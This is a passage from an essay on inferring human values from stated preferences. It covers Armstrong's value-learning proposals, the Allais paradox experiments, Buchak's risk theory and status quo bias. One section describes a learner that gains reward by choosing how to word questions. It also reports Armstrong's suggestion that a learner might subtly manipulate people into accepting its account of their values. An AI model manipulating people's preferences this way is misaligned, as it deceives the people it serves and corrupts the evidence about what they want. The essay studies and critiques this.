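Another reader asked whether these questions reveal hidden preferences or force people into a choice that they then defend to seem consistent. Someone might answer the question about Neanderthals more or less at random and later find reasons for the answer. Armstrong replied that he expected a bit of both. He didn't think the later rationalizing mattered, because the learner estimates what people would say without asking them. He expected the answers to contradict each other more often than answers to everyday questions do, but not to be random. If someone's answer changes with the wording, the pattern of changes is also information about them.

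For the robot, Armstrong suggests that the learner ask about each preference in many phrasings and record the average strength and the spread. If the robot has a meta-preference for doing so, the learner subtracts the spread from the weight, so preferences that vary a lot with the phrasing count for less. This is reasonable when the variation is noise around a settled view, but it works less well when the person has no view until someone describes the subject to them.

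In an example of this kind from the 2018 post, the man who likes bacon could eat as much as he wanted and stay slim if he had liposuction, an operation to remove fat. Armstrong assumes the operation is free of cost and risk. The man has never thought about it, so his objection to it has a weight of zero. He will come to oppose it if the first description he hears begins "lazy people can cheat by", and to favor it if that description begins "efficient people can optimise by".

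Both descriptions of the operation could be true, so we can't correct him as we could correct Lonnie. A neutral description is also hard to write. If we leave out laziness and efficiency but state plainly what the surgeon does with the tube, he may be too disgusted to consider the operation. Psychologists have measured how often wording changes people's answers, but here we only need to know that it sometimes does.

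### What the learner gains by choosing the words

So far the learner's only goal has been to find out what the man wants. But it also acts on what it learns, and if its success depends on how much reward the man gets, it has an incentive to favor some answers over others.

We can see this in the example with the adjusted weights of 0.3 and 0.675. If the man doesn't mind the operation, he can have it and eat bacon every day, which gives both rewards in full, for a total of about 0.98. If he opposes it with a weight of 0.8, that total falls to about 0.18, and the best option is bacon once a week, with a total of 0.76. The learner therefore gains about 0.22 by talking about efficient people. This can happen even if the learner has no wish to deceive him, as long as its trainers rewarded it for high totals and let it choose how to put the question.

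In 2016, Armstrong suggested that the learner should use only data it could not influence, such as what the person did last year. It would then infer what the person wanted at that time. But people do not state most of their meta-preferences in an average year, so the learner would have to infer what they would have said if asked. Armstrong saw that the learner could then influence the answers again by choosing which questions to imagine.

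His answer in 2018 was to average over possible futures. The learner considers futures in which the man has formed some opinion about the operation without "undue rigging and influence" from the learner. Within each future, it averages the weight he gives his objection over time, discounting later opinions by 0.1% per day, so an opinion he holds in about two years counts half as much as one he holds today. It then averages across the futures, weighting each by its probability.

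Suppose he hears about lazy people in half of these futures and has an objection of 0.8, while in the other half he hears about efficient people and has no objection. His objection has an average weight of 0.4, the operation is worth about 0.58, and the learner sticks to bacon once a week. But if he hears about lazy people in only a quarter of the futures, his objection has an average weight of 0.2, the operation is worth about 0.78, and the learner books the operation. Whether he has surgery depends on which futures we include in the average and how common we assume each one is.

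Armstrong leaves this undefined, though he writes that the exact definitions are vitally important and that he will have to return to them. Filling the gap seems to require further value judgments. If the man's sister tells him that only lazy people have liposuction, that may be ordinary family life or undue influence. A clinic's advertisement that praises efficient people may likewise be ordinary advertising or undue influence. A rule that barred only the learner from influencing him would be easier to state, but it would leave the sister and the clinic to decide what he values.

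### What the person would come to think

The averaging also lets the learner correct some mistakes that the man would otherwise endorse. Most people want to be slim only because they expect it to make them healthier, happier or more admired. The learner can work out how the man would react if he became slim but none of this followed, or if all of it followed without his becoming slim. It would probably find that slimness itself deserves a low weight and health or admiration a high one. This correction is much like telling Lonnie what milk does to a dehydrated stomach.

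The right approach is less clear when someone gives up a false belief and several values could take its place. Armstrong imagines a person who thinks that people have souls and pigs don't, and therefore that eating pigs is fine but altering the human body by liposuction is wrong. If they stop believing in souls, they may decide that what matters is the ability to think and suffer, and give up pork. They may decide that nothing is wrong with altering the body. Or they may keep both old opinions and defend them as natural and traditional. Armstrong would have the learner predict which way they would go. That depends on their psychology, and a persuasive vegetarian could probably change the outcome in one conversation.

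Armstrong's treatment of discipline is the most doubtful part. A man may see himself as someone who will overcome his weaknesses, and so give slimness a high weight today. The learner predicts that he will find dieting unpleasant, give up, and come to accept himself as he is, so it gives slimness a low weight from the start. Armstrong counts this as allowing for a predictable change in the man's values.

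Sometimes that will be right, because people grow out of harsh ideas about themselves. But the same reasoning would imply that an addict who will probably stop fighting his craving and accept it has only a weak wish to quit. His later acceptance would be the kind of adjusted approval that worried Rostbøll. And if the learner responds by helping him less, it makes him more likely to give up, as it predicted.

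### People who are sure of a bad rule

The proposal gives weight to what people say about how to balance their own preferences. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, a sympathetic critique of the 2019 version, objects that what people say about this would often be disastrous in practice. They may also be very sure of it. A man who has just heard the Morgenbesser story might sincerely insist that a third option should never affect his choices, because he has not thought of the cake. His confidence gives the rule a high weight, although he has considered only one example.

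One of Armstrong's two replies is to give more weight to a person's ordinary preferences when their meta-preferences seem terrible. That would protect the guest's manners, but someone has to judge which meta-preferences are terrible, and the person who holds them is badly placed to do it.

His other reply appears in the story of the robot. Two robots are sorting objects, and one says beforehand that it doesn't mind which of them does the work. Halfway through, it minds a good deal and wants to do at least as much as the other. If that robot also has a strong meta-preference for going by what it will want later, the learner can overrule its forecast, because the learner can predict those later wants better than the robot can. This is an advantage over the self-model criterion, which would have kept the mistaken forecast. But it works only for people who want their ignorance corrected, which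 excludes a man who thinks his rule needs no correction.

The critique's more general objection is that the scheme keeps asking people for isolated judgments about how to reason, with nothing to make those judgments consistent. Its author would prefer a learner that builds a detailed model of people and relies less on what they say. This would help the learner notice when someone is confidently wrong about how they will behave, but it would still need a normative assumption to identify which parts of the model are values.

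### The urge to say no

A person can also have values about the learner's answer itself. Armstrong points out that many people would reject on principle any account of their values that a machine gave them. For example, a man might say he wants bacon twice a week if the learner's answer is once, and three times if its answer is twice.

Armstrong isn't sure how much this matters. If the man would object equally to every answer, the learner can set his objection aside, because it gives no reason to choose one answer over another. If he would object more to some answers than to others, the learner can weigh the objection along with everything else. This seems right for the bacon. But the man may care less about the number of breakfasts than about deciding it himself, in which case a better estimate of the number won't satisfy him.

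In 2019, Armstrong considered having the learner work out the answer together with the person, to make them more willing to accept it. He also suggested that if we were confident the answer was safe, we might want the learner to manipulate the person subtly toward accepting it. A reader replied that someone who discovered the manipulation would trust the learner less and rebel more. If the learner has brought about the person's approval, the endorsement test also has a problem, because that approval is no longer evidence that the learner got the person's values right.

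The learner could acquire this motive from the man himself. Suppose it expects him to end up giving some value a weight of either 0 or 10, with equal probability. It uses the average, 5, which is a weight he will never have. If he also values agreeing with the learner's account of him, the learner can satisfy that value by nudging him toward 5. Armstrong notes that the man might consider this dubious.

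Some people hold values that any averaging would violate. A recovering alcoholic who wants never to drink again does not want a compromise of one drink a month, even if his craving would receive only a small weight. Armstrong gives the example of people who believe that we should always maximize total well-being and would see even a 0.01 percent departure from this as a serious loss. Accommodating such a value requires judging the whole result by how purely it follows that value, which the 2018 rule cannot do.

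### The self that answers

Sotala later raised his main objection, which was more fundamental than his puzzlement over the weights. He borrows an image from the writer Sarah Constantin, comparing the mind to a game in which a player designs a character and acts through it. The character is everything a person consciously experiences, including their opinions and self-image. The player is the learning machinery in the brain that shapes what they notice, like and fear. Sotala thinks Armstrong's method deals only with the character. For example, a woman may sincerely say she wants to be more generous, but she may want this because her brain has learned that people admire generosity. The learner would record her wish but not the reason for it.

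In a discussion of the objection, a reader answered that people are free to choose which values count. He said he identified with his character, so he didn't particularly care what the player wanted. Sotala replied with an example he admitted was silly. Suppose a man believes there should be as much cheesecake as possible, because part of his brain has come to associate cheesecake with safety. The learner finds this value and fills the world with cheesecake, but the man still doesn't feel safe.

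Armstrong's 2018 proposal can handle this case, at least in principle. The man's desire rests on a mistaken expectation that cheesecake will make him feel safer, even if he isn't aware of it. The learner would work out how he would react to having all the cheesecake he wanted without feeling any safer. It would then move the weight from cheesecake to safety, as it did from slimness to health.

The generous woman is a harder case because she may not have made a mistake. If she learned where her wish came from, she might decide that she had only wanted admiration, or she might still want to be generous, just as people still love their children after learning that they do so for evolutionary reasons. The endorsement test leaves that decision to her, which supports the character's view.

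Sotala says he is confused about what should replace Armstrong's method. He doesn't claim that the player would be a better judge, and he says the learning machinery may have no values at all, just as a neuron doesn't value firing. His objection therefore doesn't give us a second set of values to use instead, but it is a reason for the learner to tell people more about their motives before asking what they endorse.

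### Nothing to check the answer against

Another reader of Armstrong's 2019 proposal went further than Sotala, arguing that people are clusters of atoms that have preferences only relative to some way of modeling them. On this view, once we have chosen a procedure and a model, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the learner's answer against. The best the learner can do is model people as they want to be modeled. Armstrong said, more mildly, that people lack consistent preferences and that the learner should look for a good approximation that covers the contradictions. But he agrees that the learner constructs its answer rather than discovering it.

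A reader of the 2018 post asked about an imaginary man called John, who has no values and whose actions, such as sleeping, picking flowers or killing cats, come from a random generator. Neither John nor anyone else knows this. Armstrong replied that the learner would have to rely on assumptions that fit most people, so it would attribute human qualities to John and probably conclude that he was something like a "crazy basic human". It would then serve values that John never had.

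This also means we need another way to say that the learner has gone wrong. If a person's values are whatever the procedure produces, the man who gets liposuction because the learner mentioned efficient people has no grounds for complaint. Armstrong does think results can be bad. Under the conditions in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, an answer fails if it is a disaster by the person's current values or ignores something they care about strongly. These checks use the same values that went into the procedure, so they can't tell us whether bacon once a week is better than none. They can still rule out a learner that forbids the man to see his friends in case they offer him breakfast, since he would be horrified by this now, under any reasonable wording of the question.

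By September 2022, when AXRP interviewed him for *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong was working on what to do when the concepts behind a person's goals break down. His model was physics, where scientists who gave up the ether had to carry their old results over into a new framework. The man with the bacon might face a small version of this problem if a shop began to sell rashers grown from cells in a tank. Nothing he has told the learner about bacon or pigs settles whether he would count these rashers as bacon. If the learner asks him, his answer may depend on whether the question mentions the tank.

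## Gambles that break a rule of rational choice: what people endorse once shown

Economists have run the endorsement test on people who have seen their own choices break a rule of rational choice, not just heard an example like the Morgenbesser story. They get someone to make such choices, point out the conflict, and ask what the person wants to change. Much of this work goes back to two questions that the French economist Maurice Allais put to Leonard Savage, an American statistician, over lunch at a Paris conference in May 1952, where Savage had come to present a theory of rational choice.

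In the version that Savage later printed, the first question is a choice between these two gambles:

- Gamble 1 pays $500,000 for certain.
- Gamble 2 gives a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.

The second question is a choice between these:

- Gamble 3 gives an 11% chance of $500,000 and an 89% chance of nothing.
- Gamble 4 gives a 10% chance of $2,500,000 and a 90% chance of nothing.

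Many people choose Gambles 1 and 4, as Savage did. They don't want to give up a certain fortune for a gamble, even if the chance of getting nothing is only one in a hundred. But when they will probably get nothing anyway, they accept a chance of winning that is one percentage point lower for a prize five times as large.

Under Savage's theory, a rational person chooses as if each prize had a number, its utility, and picks the gamble with the highest average utility. Let nothing have a utility of 0, $500,000 a utility of *a*, and $2,500,000 a utility of *b*. Someone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 must have

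*a* > 0.89*a* + 0.10*b*, and therefore 0.11*a* > 0.10*b*.

Someone who prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 must have 0.10*b* > 0.11*a*, which is the opposite. No values of *a* and *b* satisfy both inequalities, so we can't explain the two preferences by the person's caution, or by a second million meaning less to them than the first.

This pair of choices breaks the independence axiom, the rule that outcomes shared by two gambles should not affect the choice between them. Gambles 1 and 2 share an 89% chance of $500,000. Replacing that with an 89% chance of nothing turns them into Gambles 3 and 4.

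Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues found a systematic preference for the Allais pattern that noise cannot explain. Their method separates noise from preference without assuming a particular theory of choice. Some of the choices that fit the pattern could still be careless, and those would reflect no drive to sort.

### Savage's hundred tickets

Savage describes in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) how he changed his mind. He imagined that a draw from 100 numbered tickets would settle each gamble, and wrote out the prizes:

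| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

If any ticket from 12 to 100 comes up, Savage's choice of gamble makes no difference in either question, so he only had to think about tickets 1 to 11. For those tickets, the two questions are identical. In both, he is deciding whether to give up $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He found that he would rather keep the $500,000, so he stayed with Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

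This was an endorsement test he ran on himself. He wrote that he still felt drawn to his first answers, but that in changing one of them he had "corrected an error". Like the unwilling addict, he still had the drive but rejected it.

It is less clear which drive Savage disowned. Psychologists often explain the Allais pattern by people's attraction to certainty, which only Gamble 1 offers. Yet Savage kept Gamble 1 and gave up Gamble 4. He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio because it barely changes the total, until he realizes that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car. By analogy, Savage's mistake was to treat the difference between 10% and 11% as trivial. Someone else could accept the same table, decide to take the ten chances in eleven, and switch from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, disowning the attraction to certainty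 instead. The axiom shows that two choices conflict, but which one was the mistake depends on the person's tastes.

The table is also only one way to present the choice, and it favors Savage's side. It splits the certain $500,000 into three columns, so a reader no longer sees it as a guarantee. *On rereading Savage* (2021) uses the gambles to show what the axioms imply, but doesn't treat the gambles as grounds for dismissing the axioms. Allais did. He thought a reasonable person could look at the whole gamble and care that nothing could go wrong.

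### Hearing an argument from someone else

Savage had built his theory around the rule he was testing, so we can't infer much about other people from his revision. In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon published an early test of whether other people would also revise their choices. According to *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022), he gave people decisions designed to make them break Savage's rules, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) criticizes such early experiments for their small samples, weak or missing payments, and the experimenters' part in guiding the revisions. When an expert explains in person why two answers conflict, people may change one out of embarrassment.

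In "Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?" (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked 29 people about a version of the Allais gambles, with imaginary money. Those who had broken Savage's axiom then read an argument for following it, and those who had followed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. When the participants answered again, the Allais pattern was still the most common. In a second experiment, Slovic and Tversky also had people rate how far they agreed with the arguments.

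Researchers at the University of Osnabrück repeated the main test with 147 people and real payments, which averaged about €13. Before reading anything, 60 people broke the axiom. Of those, 32 followed it after reading Savage's argument. But 33 of the 87 people who had followed the axiom broke it after reading Allais's argument, so the number of people breaking it went from 60 to 61.

The arguments did change which kind of violation people made. At first, the violations were split fairly evenly between the Allais pattern and its reverse, in which a person takes the risk when a sure prize is available and plays it safe when one isn't. Afterward, 50 people showed the Allais pattern and 11 showed the reverse. There is no well-known argument for the reverse pattern, and 16 people abandoned it for choices that followed the axiom. Among those who started with the Allais pattern, 17 kept it after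 reading Savage's argument and 16 switched to following the axiom.

Reflection corrected most of the violations that people couldn't give a reason for, but the axiom and the Allais pattern each still had many supporters. We don't know how a second argument would have affected the people who changed sides. In a further experiment at Osnabrück, some people saw one argument and others saw both, and the two groups switched about equally often. That counts against the suspicion that participants just followed whichever argument they were given.

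### Choosing the rule before seeing the conflict

These experiments let people change their gambles without first asking them whether they wanted to follow the axiom. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) distinguishes this direct confrontation from Nielsen and Rehbeck's approach, which first asks people to endorse a rule in the abstract.

Nielsen and Rehbeck recruited 110 people, mainly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They explained six rules using colored circles that stood for gambles with prizes of up to $30. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves, knowing that their pay might depend on the result. They then chose among actual gambles from earlier experiments. Finally, a screen showed each person the rules they had selected beside the choices that broke them. Participants could change their choices,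 drop the rule, do both, or do neither.

Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each rule to see whether people would accept any rule an experimenter offered. One opposite, for instance, was that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. Participants selected the standard rules about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10% of the time. However, people who had selected a rule broke it about as often as people who had not.

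Two of the six rules are forms of independence. The one that Nielsen and Rehbeck simply call independence requires that someone who prefers one gamble to another still prefer it after the same chance of a third gamble is mixed into both. Branch independence requires that someone make the same choice when a part shared by both gambles is replaced with another shared part. The usual choices in the Allais gambles break branch independence directly. The table gives the results for both rules, along with those from a simpler online experiment in which 500 people considered only independence.

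| Rule the person had selected | Conflicts | Changed the gambles to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Its opposite, laboratory | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Its opposite, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |
| Branch independence, laboratory | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |

In the few remaining cases, people changed both or changed the gambles in a way that still broke the rule.

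Across all six rules, people changed their gambles in 47% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards, though they don't say this of violations in general. The evidence for independence is weaker. People most often left the conflict unresolved, and online, 31% changed their gambles to fit independence, the same share as changed them to fit its opposite, a rule designed to be unappealing. So changing a gamble to fit independence doesn't show that the person endorses it.

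The figures for branch independence appear to support Savage more, since nobody dropped the rule. But they come from one pair of questions and 22 conflicts, and there were only eight conflicts for the opposite rule.

Bayle and colleagues reanalyzed the data rule by rule, accounting for the fact that one person could contribute many conflicts. They confirmed that people prefer the standard rules to their opposites. But for only two of the six rules were people more likely to change a conflicting choice to fit the standard rule than to fit its opposite. These were the rule for ranking A, B and C and the rule Morgenbesser broke. They found no such difference for either form of independence, although Nielsen and Rehbeck's method does show one for branch independence. In a new online experiment with 451 people, Bayle and colleagues tested only the Morgenbesser rule and again found that people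 treated their violations as mistakes, though the effect was smaller.

### Why people might hold out

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people revise less when a rule is hard to apply. Anyone can see what is wrong with the pie order, but it takes some work to see that two pairs of gambles differ only in a part that both gambles in each pair share. On this explanation, many people who keep the Allais pattern would give it up if they understood the conflict better.

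The online experiment gives a reason to doubt this. Participants took a cognitive reflection test, made up of short puzzles that tempt people toward a quick wrong answer. Among below-average scorers, 36% changed their gambles to fit the independence axiom and 17% dropped the axiom. Among above-average scorers, 27% changed their gambles and 30% dropped the axiom. If poor reasoning were the main thing keeping people from the axiom, we would expect better reasoners to move toward it more often. Higher scorers did leave fewer conflicts unresolved, so some people probably changed nothing because they found the task difficult.

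Mongin (2019) would give such differences a larger role. He proposes collecting people's reflective judgments as well as their choices, and paying special attention to the people whose judgments show them to be rational. He thinks that if some of these people endorse a rule, their endorsement supports it in a way that a count of choices can't. He draws on experiments that followers of Allais ran in the 1970s. A puzzle score is a crude substitute for Mongin's way of selecting people, but the high scorers were almost evenly divided, so listening only to them would not have settled the matter in Savage's favor.

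Tiredness also plays a part. In a version of the laboratory experiment where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved and 65% of their last. After an hour of questions about gambles, someone may leave a conflict unresolved because they want to finish.

### Simpler rules and a second visit

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, dealt with the difficulty by breaking independence into six simpler rules. They asked 596 Cornell students to make imaginary retirement investments and presented the same investments in several ways. When a student's answers to two versions differed, the researchers showed the student both on screen and asked whether it made sense to choose differently or the choices should be the same. The student could keep both answers, change either one, or swap them. Two to four weeks later,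 237 of the students returned to repeat the process.

These 237 students revised conflicting answers to agree 46.0% of the time. Benjamin and colleagues also asked about pairs of answers that already agreed, to test whether being asked was enough to make students change an answer, and students changed those pairs only 1.9% of the time. The students started with 22.4% of the possible inconsistencies and had 8.4% by the end of the second visit.

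This is the best evidence for Savage's side, but the procedure put more pressure on people to revise than the others did. Each visit included two rounds of questions about inconsistencies, so a student who had declined to revise could face the same conflict again half an hour later. The control pairs show that students did not change their answers at random. But because those pairs contained no conflict, they can't show how many students gave in after being asked about the same conflict repeatedly.

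Of the students who revised their choices, 45.7% said they had made a mistake at first, and only about 1% said they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted. Another 38.4% said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count this last group as endorsing the rules, because deliberation seems to have helped them understand their preferences. But the procedure may instead have given them preferences they did not have when they arrived.

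One way to test whether the revisions were arbitrary is to check whether students ended up with the same answers on both visits. Their answers at the start of the two visits agreed 68.1% of the time, and their answers at the end agreed 72.2% of the time. This rise is small but too large to be chance, so the revisions were not arbitrary. Revising mostly made the answers students gave on a single day more consistent with each other.

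Reconsideration did not reduce violations of one of the six rules, which is that people should make the same later choice whether or not they turned down a safe investment to get there. Students broke it in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. Giving up a safe option may also explain the Allais pattern. A person who picks Gamble 2 and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain $500,000, while a person who picks Gamble 4 and wins nothing has less to regret. But when Benjamin and colleagues tested a model in which the forgone safe payment changes how people see the later risk, it predicted that people would become bolder, and about as many became more cautious as became bolder.

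One participant told Nielsen and Rehbeck that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and switched them all to what the rule would have picked. People may also revise, then, because they can barely decide between two gambles and use the rule to break the tie. In that case their revision is sincere, but they had little drive to disown in the first place.

### Caring about risk as something a person may want

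In *Savage Revisited* (1986), Shafer argued that Savage's case for his postulates depends heavily on assumptions that experiments had refuted, so its defenders could not dismiss people's actual choices as irrelevant. Lara Buchak goes further in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), arguing that a rational person may choose the Allais pattern after full reflection.

In Savage's theory, a person has utilities for the prizes and probabilities for the outcomes, and these settle every choice. Buchak adds a third element, how much the person lets a chance of doing better make up for the risk of doing worse. She represents it by a function *r* that turns each probability into a weight between 0 and 1. For a gamble whose prizes have utilities *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃, from worst to best, the value is

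*u*₁ + *r*(*p*₂)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*p*₃)(*u*₃ − *u*₂),

where *p*₂ is the probability of getting at least the middle prize and *p*₃ is the probability of getting the best one. The person starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by *r*. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², a 10% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 0.01, so the person cares much more about what is nearly guaranteed.

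Suppose a woman gives nothing a utility of 0, $500,000 a utility of 1 and $2,500,000 a utility of 2.

| | Expected utility | Value with *r*(*p*) = *p*² |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1.00 | 1.0000 |
| Gamble 2 | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| Gamble 3 | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.20 | 0.0200 |

By expected utility, she should choose Gambles 2 and 4. With Buchak's weights, she chooses Gambles 1 and 4 without making an arithmetic error. Tickets 12 to 100 matter to her because they help make the $500,000 certain in Gamble 1. Savage's column-by-column comparison leaves this out, because the certainty depends on all the columns together.

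Buchak argues that people have to decide for themselves how to trade a better guarantee against a chance of something more, and that their ends and the probabilities don't determine the answer. An average describes what would happen over many draws, but the woman gets only one. On this view, her attention to the worst case is a value, and a helper who moved her into Gamble 2 would be overruling something she wants.

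One drawback of her choices is that they can lead her to refuse free information. Suppose she holds Gamble 1 and then hears that the ticket is between 1 and 11. She can now keep $500,000, worth 1 to her, or swap it for ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000, worth about 1.65. She would swap, and might pay to do so. Yet planning in advance to swap if the ticket is between 1 and 11 amounts to choosing Gamble 2, which she turned down. If she foresees that she would swap, she will prefer not to hear about the ticket. Savage's defenders regard refusing free information as a sign of irrationality, while Buchak accepts that a rational person may sometimes refuse it.

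We can read this refusal like the decision to cover up a number before pricing chocolates. On that reading, the woman with Gamble 1 opposes the effect of the news, so her wish for a guarantee would be the value and her later wish to swap would be the bias. This reverses the usual verdict on the Allais pattern, and it depends on favoring her view before the draw over her later one.

Savage and Buchak each thought about these gambles for far longer than any participant in an experiment. Savage rejected his own choices, while Buchak concluded that people may stand by them. Because the endorsement test depends only on what each person wants, the same pattern of choice is a bias in Savage and a value in someone who agrees with Buchak.

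### A person who declines to revise

Suppose most people who see Savage's table change their minds, but a woman who chose Gambles 1 and 4 looks at it and keeps both. For independence, assuming that most people revise is generous to Savage, since the share who did so in these experiments ranged from about a third to just over half.

Before a person has been asked, the majority's view is evidence about hers. A pension fund choosing for thousands of members it could not consult could reasonably guess that most of them would want their choices to fit the axiom. Once she has declined to revise her choices, we no longer have to guess, and what matters is why people decline. The Cornell students explained 56.8% of their refusals to revise by saying that the two situations were different enough to justify different choices, and 24.9% by saying that some of the options were equally good. The first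 explanation suggests a value, while someone who gives the second would not mind much if a helper followed the axiom.

We can find out more by asking her to explain Savage's argument in her own words, and by asking again when she isn't tired. If she can't say why tickets 12 to 100 are supposed to be irrelevant, the fact that other people changed their choices is a good reason to explain it again. If she can, and still wants the guarantee, the others' changes show only that they wanted something else. We might think her unwise, but that would be our judgment, not the result of her reflection.

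Nielsen and Rehbeck's policy suggestion is limited in the same way. They propose that an adviser might benefit someone who breaks the axiom by giving them what it recommends, provided the person wants to follow it. In nearly half of their laboratory conflicts over independence, people said they wanted to follow the axiom but kept the gambles that broke it. The endorsement test gives conflicting results for these people, because they have endorsed both the rule and the exception. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that people may reasonably keep a rule in general while departing from it in a particular case. An adviser could then apply the rule to investments the person has never examined, and leave alone the one they have examined and decided to keep.

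## Attachment to the status quo: reflection that shares the bias

Someone who studies Savage's table and keeps both of her gambles may want the guarantee, or she may simply dislike changing her answers. If she dislikes change in general, this will also affect how she reflects on her answers, and keeping them will seem right to her whether or not she wants the guarantee.

A retired teacher has lived for forty years in a house with steep stairs. His daughter has found him a ground-floor flat near her own, with a garden small enough for him to manage. He says he would rather stay. She asks whether he is glad to be so attached to the house, and after thinking about it for a week, he says he is. Under the endorsement test, his attachment is a value, and she should stop trying to persuade him to move.

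But his attachment probably influenced that week of thinking too. He could picture the house in every season, but he had only a drawing of the flat. He counted his study as something he would lose, but thought of a home with no stairs only as something he had managed without. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) points out that changes usually bring both gains and losses, so people who give more weight to losses tend to favor what they already have. The teacher could have reached the same answer whether his attachment is part of what he wants or keeps him from a life he would like better.

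### How much a yes tells us

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a drive is a value once the person has said yes to it:

*P*(value | yes) = *P*(value) *P*(yes | value) / [*P*(value) *P*(yes | value) + *P*(bias) *P*(yes | bias)].

Here *P*(yes | value) is the chance that the person says yes if the drive is a value, and *P*(yes | bias) is the chance that they say yes if it is a bias. We invented the figures below for illustration.

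Suppose the daughter starts out thinking that her father's attachment is equally likely to be a value or a bias, and expects him to say yes 90% of the time if it is a value. If people with such a bias usually notice it when they reflect, they might say yes only 20% of the time. His yes then raises the probability of a value to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. But if the attachment also shapes their reflection, they might say yes 85% of the time. The probability is then 0.45/(0.45 + 0.425), or about 51%, and she has learned almost nothing. If she had started at 30%, she would have ended at 31%.

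She could ask him again at Christmas and at Easter. This helps if people endorse a bias through separate accidents, such as being tired or misunderstanding the question, because the accidents are unlikely to happen three times in a row. It doesn't help if the same attachment produces the answer each time, because the second and third answers then just repeat the first. The table shows the probability that the drive is a value in each case.

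| How often people say yes to a bias | After one yes | After three, if the answers are independent | After three, if each person always gives the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 99% | 82% |
| 85% | 51% | 54% | 51% |

The teacher's case is close to the last column, because he will have the same forty years of memories at Easter. His verdict never changes, unlike that of the philosopher who used heroin, whose changing verdicts were the problem. But this stability isn't reassuring if it comes from the teacher's attachment.

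We also can't easily tell which row applies. We would need to count how many people endorse their attachment in a group where we already knew it was a bias. The endorsement test can't identify that group, because it classifies everyone who endorses their attachment as having a value.

### Customers who would not trade places

Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of California electricity customers that suggests how strongly people's starting points affect what they prefer. One group of customers had much more reliable service than the other. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose what they already had and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the reliable service.

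A customer from either group could probably have defended their choice sensibly, by talking about the freezer or the bill. But unless the two groups had very different needs, many of them would have defended the opposite choice if they had been in the other group. We can see the influence only by comparing them with people who started somewhere else, as with the students who priced keyboards after looking at their social security numbers.

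In another experiment, students received either a decorated mug or a large bar of Swiss chocolate for filling out a questionnaire, and could then swap. About 90% kept what they had. Because the experimenters had assigned the gifts at random, we would expect about half of the students to have received the one they liked less. Bostrom and Ord allow that keeping it may not have been a mistake, since some students may have grown fond of the mug in the few minutes they had owned it, and so had a real preference for it. Fondness is less likely to explain a study in which people imagined investing an inheritance. They chose an option much more often when they were told that much of the money was already in it.

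More information would not necessarily change such choices. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, notes that the effect appears even where people seem to know as much about the alternatives as about what they have. An idealized adviser would therefore share the teacher's attachment unless his makers removed it. They could do this by hiding from him which home the teacher already lives in, but Nebel objects that this assumes, without argument, that the status quo is irrelevant.

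### The contented subordinate

In "Servility and Self-Respect" (1973), the philosopher Thomas Hill describes a wife who defers to her husband in everything. She buys the clothes he prefers, invites the guests he wants, and willingly moves to another city for his job, treating her own friendships as insignificant by comparison (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*). Hill says she is happy, but he still thinks something is wrong because she doesn't appreciate that she has the same moral standing as her husband.

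If we ask the deferential housewife whether she approves of her deference, she will say yes. Her answer is even harder to interpret than the teacher's, because deference is a habit of putting her own judgment second. If she feels unsure, she may ask her husband. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, calls this the paradox of the deferential housewife and compares it to the older paradox of the willing slave.

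Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses one way such contentment can arise. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Philosophers call this kind of preference adaptive, because the person has come to want what they can get. Elster distinguishes the fox from someone who deliberately trains themselves to want less. The fox doesn't know that the height of the vine has changed his opinion of the grapes, so he would sincerely endorse that opinion.

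The wife may have adapted in the same way. If she once wanted a career and saw no chance of having one, she may have stopped wanting it because wanting it was painful. Her happiness would then show that the adjustment worked, but not that she would have disliked the career. Nebel draws a related distinction between having a preference and getting what one prefers. It may be good for a short child to stop wishing to be the world's best basketball player, but that doesn't make the life the child settles for better than life as the world's best player.

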